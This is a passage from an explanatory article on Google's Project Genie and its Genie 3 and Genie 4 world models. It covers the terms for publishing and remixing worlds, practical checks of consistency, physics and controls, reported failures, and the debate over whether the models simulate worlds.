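The watermark wouldn't show who had an idea first. If two users remixed the same pond world, both would get watermarked videos, and Google hasn't said that the mark identifies the user or links a remix to its source.

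### Publishing, credit and reuse

Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* places Labs.google, the site that hosts Project Genie, under the company's general terms of service. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such agreements, reproduces two relevant clauses.

The first lets users keep "any intellectual property rights that you have" in their content, as quoted by ConductAtlas. The words "that you have" are important because a user who invents a character may have rights in it, but someone who generates a world around Mario doesn't acquire any rights in Mario.

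The second clause gives Google a licence to use that content. According to ConductAtlas, Google may publicly display anything a user has made visible to others. It may also pass its rights on to other users so that "the services" can "work as designed". Remixing is part of how the gallery works, so this wording probably lets another subscriber open a published pond and turn it into an ice rink. It is much less clear whether that subscriber could sell the original creator's character in a game.

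Neither clause requires a remixer to credit the original creator, and Google's help page doesn't mention credit. Creators who want to be named may want to check what the gallery displays before they publish. It is safest to assume that others can reuse anything in a published world, including an uploaded photograph if the app passes it on.

Unpublished worlds aren't entirely private either. Google Labs warns that trained reviewers may see users' interactions, which it keeps for up to 18 months, separately from their Google accounts. It uses automated tools to remove identifying details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Turning off the history in the tool's library keeps future interactions from being reviewed or used to improve Google's models. Google Labs still tells users not to enter any confidential information, which would rule out sketching a company's unannounced product.

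Developers who build on Genie 4 through the Gemini API need to read a different agreement. Google says most of its developer API products have their own terms, so permission to remix a world in the app doesn't automatically extend to a product built with the API.

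## How to judge a generated world, and where it fails

A picture can be beautiful in a world where the user can walk straight through the walls, so looks alone are a poor test. Six short checks cover more ground, and they fit into one session if the user designs the world for them. An invented test prompt might be:

Environment: "A paved courtyard with high brick walls on all four sides. A green door in the far wall has the number 7 painted on it. Three clay pots stand to the left of the door. An orange football lies in the middle of the paving."

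Character: "A woman in a yellow raincoat. She walks slowly and kicks anything loose in her path."

Third person is the better view here because it shows what her feet do to the ball.

### Six checks for one session

| Check | What to do | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening view | Count things before moving | One door with a legible 7, three pots, one football | A fourth pot, a second ball, a smeared 7 |
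| Turn away and back | Turn until the door is out of sight, wait five seconds, turn back | The same pots in the same order | A pot has changed shape, or the door has moved along the wall |
| Wall | Hold W against the bricks for three seconds, then back away with S | She stops at the wall, and the courtyard is still there behind her | She walks through, or the wall retreats as she approaches |
| Loose object | Walk into the football | It moves when she touches it, rolls away and slows down | It moves too early, sticks to her foot or vanishes |
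| Held key | Hold D for two seconds and let go | She goes right after a short delay and stops after a similar one | She ignores the key, goes the wrong way or keeps walking |
| Two live edits | Type "It starts to rain." Once the paving is wet, type "A dog comes in through the green door." | The dog arrives in the rain | The rain stops when the dog appears |

The edits come last because they change the scene and could spoil the other results. It helps to have both sentences ready to paste. The launch version of the app had no live edits, so only the first five checks apply to the January tests described below.

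The turn is the easiest check to misread because the prompt asks for three pots, so the model could lose the original pots and still generate three new ones from the text. A detail the prompt doesn't mention, such as a chip in the rim of the middle pot, is a better target. If the chip reappears, the information almost certainly came from the earlier frames. Five seconds is also an easy test of Genie 3's one-minute memory. In a three-minute session, the user can look away for 90 seconds and try again.

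The wall check also tests memory, especially in first person. When the user stands against the wall, the newest frames show only bricks, so the model has to use older frames to redraw the courtyard as the user backs away. If a street appears instead, the model has failed to preserve the courtyard, even though it handled the collision correctly.

Pushing the football once proves little, since footballs near people's feet usually roll forwards in videos. The user can walk round and push it from the other side, which should send it back the way it came. Pushing one of the clay pots is a good comparison, because the pot should scrape or topple rather than roll.

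In the key check, a delay isn't a failure if it is about the same each time (see "720p at 24 frames per second"). Another check is to let go of the keyboard for a few seconds. The woman may shift her weight, but she shouldn't start walking across the courtyard by herself.

### A stricter test of physics

The downloaded video allows the user to measure something. Suppose the user keeps the camera still and types "A football falls from the top of the wall." An object that falls from rest covers a distance of

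d = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time since it began to fall. Halfway through the time, then, it has covered only a quarter of the distance.

The ball should take about 0.78 seconds, or 19 frames, to fall from a wall three metres high. After nine or ten frames, it should have dropped about 75 centimetres, a quarter of the height. The user doesn't need to know the height of the wall, because the quarter rule holds for any short drop in which air resistance is small. If the ball is already halfway down at the halfway frame, it is falling at a constant speed, which many viewers would miss at normal playback speed.

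### Why one run isn't enough

Genie produces a different result on each run, even from the same prompt. Suppose a pot goes missing in one run out of five. A user who runs the check once has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and one who runs it five times still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Ten clean runs are still fairly weak evidence, since a fault that occurs in 26% of runs would be absent from all ten about 5% of the time.

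The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, recommends a similar approach for Genie 4, repeating each test, changing the conditions and counting the failures over many runs, including the unimpressive ones. It also suggests asking an AI agent to pick up an object, put it down and return to it after doing several other things. This test is harder than the pot check because the object should be where the agent left it, not where the opening picture shows it.

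### What testers found in the launch version

Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes how a tester uploaded a famous photograph to Project Genie in the week it opened. The picture, taken by Dorothea Lange in the 1930s, shows Dust Bowl migrant workers. (Starling Lab is a joint initiative of Stanford and the University of Southern California that works on data integrity.) Walking around inside the scene, the tester saw a shack ahead and, after turning round, a dusty landscape full of detail that suited the period.

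The landscape was an impressive invention, but it didn't test the model's memory. Lange's photograph doesn't show what was behind her, so any plausible scene would do. Turning back to the shack would have been a stricter test.

The scene held together for about 30 seconds, with consistent lighting and believable buildings. Then, as the tester kept moving, the textures softened and the shapes became less distinct. This is only one tester's account of one photograph. Thirty seconds is well within Genie 3's one-minute memory, so the model probably hadn't lost the early frames. More likely, small errors had built up from frame to frame.

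Starling Lab was more troubled by how good the first half-minute was. There was no visible boundary between what came from the photograph and what the model had made up, and the tester could tell them apart only because they knew the original. Anyone who uses Project Genie to explore a historical picture would do well to keep the original open and treat everything beyond its edges as invented.

Jay Peters had more basic trouble in his test for The Verge, which Digitpatrox reposted. Apart from the Nintendo imitations described under World sketching, he reported input lag, moments when he lost control of his character and a road that turned into grass. The first two are failures of the key check. The road is harder to classify because real roads can end in fields. It would be a failure of consistency only if the grass replaced a stretch of road he had already seen.

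Fruchter told Peters that Google didn't yet regard Project Genie as a finished product for daily use. That seems fair, because the steering sometimes stops working.

### How long Genie 3 holds together

Google discussed Genie 3's consistency at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, and two outlets reported different figures for how long a world stays consistent. TechSpot reported that the model could keep a world consistent for around a minute before the scene quickly broke down into "chaotic, hallucinated graphics". TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* puts the limit at a few minutes.

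The shorter figure fits the Dust Bowl test better. It also matches the length of Genie 3's visual memory, but it may come from confusing a minute of memory with a minute of consistency. The longer figure is close to the several minutes that Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed in August 2025.

TechSpot adds that worlds in the initial release of Genie 3 stayed consistent for only a few seconds. This is hard to believe, because the Greek temple in Google's first preview did so for 40 seconds. TechSpot may have meant an earlier Genie model or used a stricter definition of consistency.

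How long a generated world stays consistent depends on how the user moves through it and which object they check. On a slow walk round a courtyard, the model redraws the same few things, while on a fast flight down a canyon it keeps producing new ones. In the courtyard, the pots might stay consistent for three minutes and the number on the door for only 20 seconds. A user who cares about a particular object will learn more by looking away from it and back than from a single figure in minutes for the whole world.

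At the conference, Alexandre Moufarek of Google DeepMind said Genie 3 was nowhere near the point where he and his colleagues could simply make a game with it.

### Which faults Google acknowledges

Google also lists most of the failures above. At launch, Rivas and colleagues warned about physics, control and delay. Google's help page for the Genie 3 version gives more detail, and Google DeepMind publishes a separate list for Genie 4.

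| Fault | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| World doesn't match the prompt or picture | Acknowledged | Acknowledged only for lettering and real places |
| Character runs backwards or won't respond | Acknowledged; loss of control "being improved" | Not listed |
| Controls respond late | Acknowledged; "being improved" | Not listed |
| Picture gets darker | Acknowledged; "being improved" | Not listed |
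| Objects change or disappear | Google claimed several minutes of consistency | Acknowledged |
| Physics goes wrong | Acknowledged | Not listed separately |
| Several characters interact badly | Acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| Sound is inaccurate | No sound | Acknowledged |

The empty-looking entries for Genie 4 are little reassurance, because the Genie 3 help page covers faults of the whole app, including its servers, while the Genie 4 list covers the model. Google DeepMind may have fixed the character that runs backwards, or may have left that fault for a help page to list. The reported delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds in the developer version suggests that slow controls, at least, remain.

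In August 2025, Google presented consistency as one of Genie 3's strengths and left it off the list of limitations. For Genie 4, it is the first limitation listed. Google DeepMind now says that drift is more noticeable with complex edits, longer sessions and movement through the scene. Live edits give the model more ways to go wrong, and Google may have become more candid, so the change in the list doesn't show that Genie 4 is less consistent than Genie 3.

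Gangwar reported that Google announced Genie 4 with more realistic physics and human movement. Google DeepMind promises worlds in which objects collide and water flows. These claims describe what the model can do on a good run and don't include failure rates.

Google doesn't explain why the picture darkens, but a very small error may build up from frame to frame. If every frame were 0.1% darker than the one before, viewers wouldn't notice the change between neighbouring frames, but the picture would keep only 24% of its brightness after 1,440 frames, or one minute of video. To check for darkening, the user can return the camera to the original view before the recording ends, then compare the first and last frames of the downloaded video.

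### Flaws in Google's own Genie 4 footage

Public evidence about Genie 4 is thinner. Some of the most specific comes from people who studied Google's launch videos and posted what they saw on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Popular AI collected three of their observations on 30 October, before Genie 4 reached Project Genie:

- A second castle appears during the dragon ride as the camera moves.
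- A castle tower changes from square to round within about 11 seconds.
- A man on a motorcycle near Hong Kong acquires a helmet.

Two of these failures also contradict their prompts. In Google DeepMind's motorcycle prompt, the man wears no helmet and the woman behind him does. The model may have given him a helmet because she has one, though this is a guess. The dragon prompt includes "a huge castle", so a second castle contradicts the prompt as well as the earlier frames.

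These remarks come from viewers, not a controlled test, but they carry some weight because other people can check them against the same moments in the footage. Google chose these clips to advertise the model and, according to Popular AI, shortened the sequences, so a user should expect at least as many faults in an ordinary session.

A crowd is probably a harder case than a castle. One of Google DeepMind's prompts describes a Japanese railway station in the 1980s, with passengers all along the platform. When a passenger walks behind a pillar, a different person in a similar coat may come out on the other side, and most viewers would assume it was the same person. To check whether it is, the user would have to follow one passenger with a distinctive bag past several obstructions.

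### The missing scores

A benchmark would replace such anecdotes with a score from a fixed set of tests. For physics, it might compare the path of a generated ball with the measured path of a real one. For control, it might enter a known list of key presses and count how many produced the right movement. For consistency, it could move the camera along a route back to its starting point, then compare the first and last pictures.

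Each kind of score can mislead by itself, so it is better to report them separately than to average them. A model that barely moves the camera would score very well on consistency, because the last picture would resemble the first. A model that responds correctly to every key press but redraws the courtyard each time would score well on control.

Google hasn't given figures like these for its recent models. Popular AI points out that the Genie 4 launch examples show physical behaviour but offer no reproducible benchmark. The August 2025 post on Genie 3 compares the model with Genie 2 and others on resolution, control and delay, but gives no error rate for physics or memory. The first Genie, in 2024, was better documented, since its researchers measured how much a player's actions changed the video.

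Without scores, there is no good way to quantify the improvement from Genie 3 to Genie 4. A user with access to both can roughly compare them by running the courtyard prompt ten times in each and counting the lost pots, though ten runs are too few to establish much.

### Does Genie simulate a world or predict plausible pictures?

Google describes Genie as a simulator. Parker-Holder and Fruchter went further in the abstract of a keynote at the AI research conference NeurIPS, where they wrote that Genie 3 has a "rich" understanding of the world. Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore realistic environments "a key stepping stone" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

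The best evidence on this side is the temple, whose trees stayed in place without a 3D map. To draw them correctly from a new angle, the model must keep some information about where they stand, in whatever form. Similarly, training a model to predict the result of any action a user might take strongly favours learning the regularities of physics, because memorised clips won't cover every case. Popular AI, though critical of Genie 4, accepts that a model can learn something useful about physical behaviour this way.

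Parker-Holder and Fruchter also point to their experiment with the SIMA agent, where they say the model's consistency made longer sequences of actions possible. This is better evidence of consistency than an attractive clip, because an agent can't get far if the room changes at every turn. But SIMA only had to succeed within the generated world. If a door there opened too easily, SIMA would still have reached its goal, and the experiment wouldn't show whether the same actions work on a real door.

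In TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, Eric Hal Schwartz calls the model extraordinary but argues that making convincing fake worlds doesn't mean that AI understands the real one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds that a truly general AI needs to understand the physical world. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) says this includes how liquids behave and how living things act, which is hard for Genie 3 to learn by predicting frames.

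The sceptics' best evidence is the kind of mistake Genie makes. When a square tower becomes round, or a motorcyclist becomes a man in a helmet, the new picture is plausible but doesn't match how the object looked before. A program that stored the tower's shape would be unlikely to make this mistake, while one built to produce believable pictures might make it often.

However, Popular AI says that such errors don't prove Genie 4 has no internal representation of space. The model could have a decent rough map and lose the details, just as people can misremember a building and still have some idea where it was.

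Prediction and simulation also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Forecasters, for example, predict the weather by simulating the atmosphere. Genie was trained to predict, and it is still unclear how much simulation it learned in order to do so. The answer may well be different for stationary trees than for flowing liquids.

The two accounts lead to different predictions in unusual situations. A model that relies on what usually happens will do well with an ordinary football, so the user could change the prompt to "The football is made of solid concrete" and have the woman kick it. A simulation that takes weight into account should barely move the ball. If it flies across the courtyard, the football's familiar look has influenced the result more than the stated material. The fault might still lie in how the model handles text, so it would be sensible to try a concrete block as well.

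These checks can't show what goes on inside the network, because the user sees only the pictures. A user who turns back and finds the chip still in the middle pot can conclude that the information survived, but not in what form. Researchers with access to the model could try to read the football's position from the numbers inside the network while the ball is out of view. They could then alter those numbers and see whether the ball turns up somewhere else when the camera returns. If it did, Genie would be using something like a stored position. Google hasn't published a test like that for Genie 3 or Genie 4.
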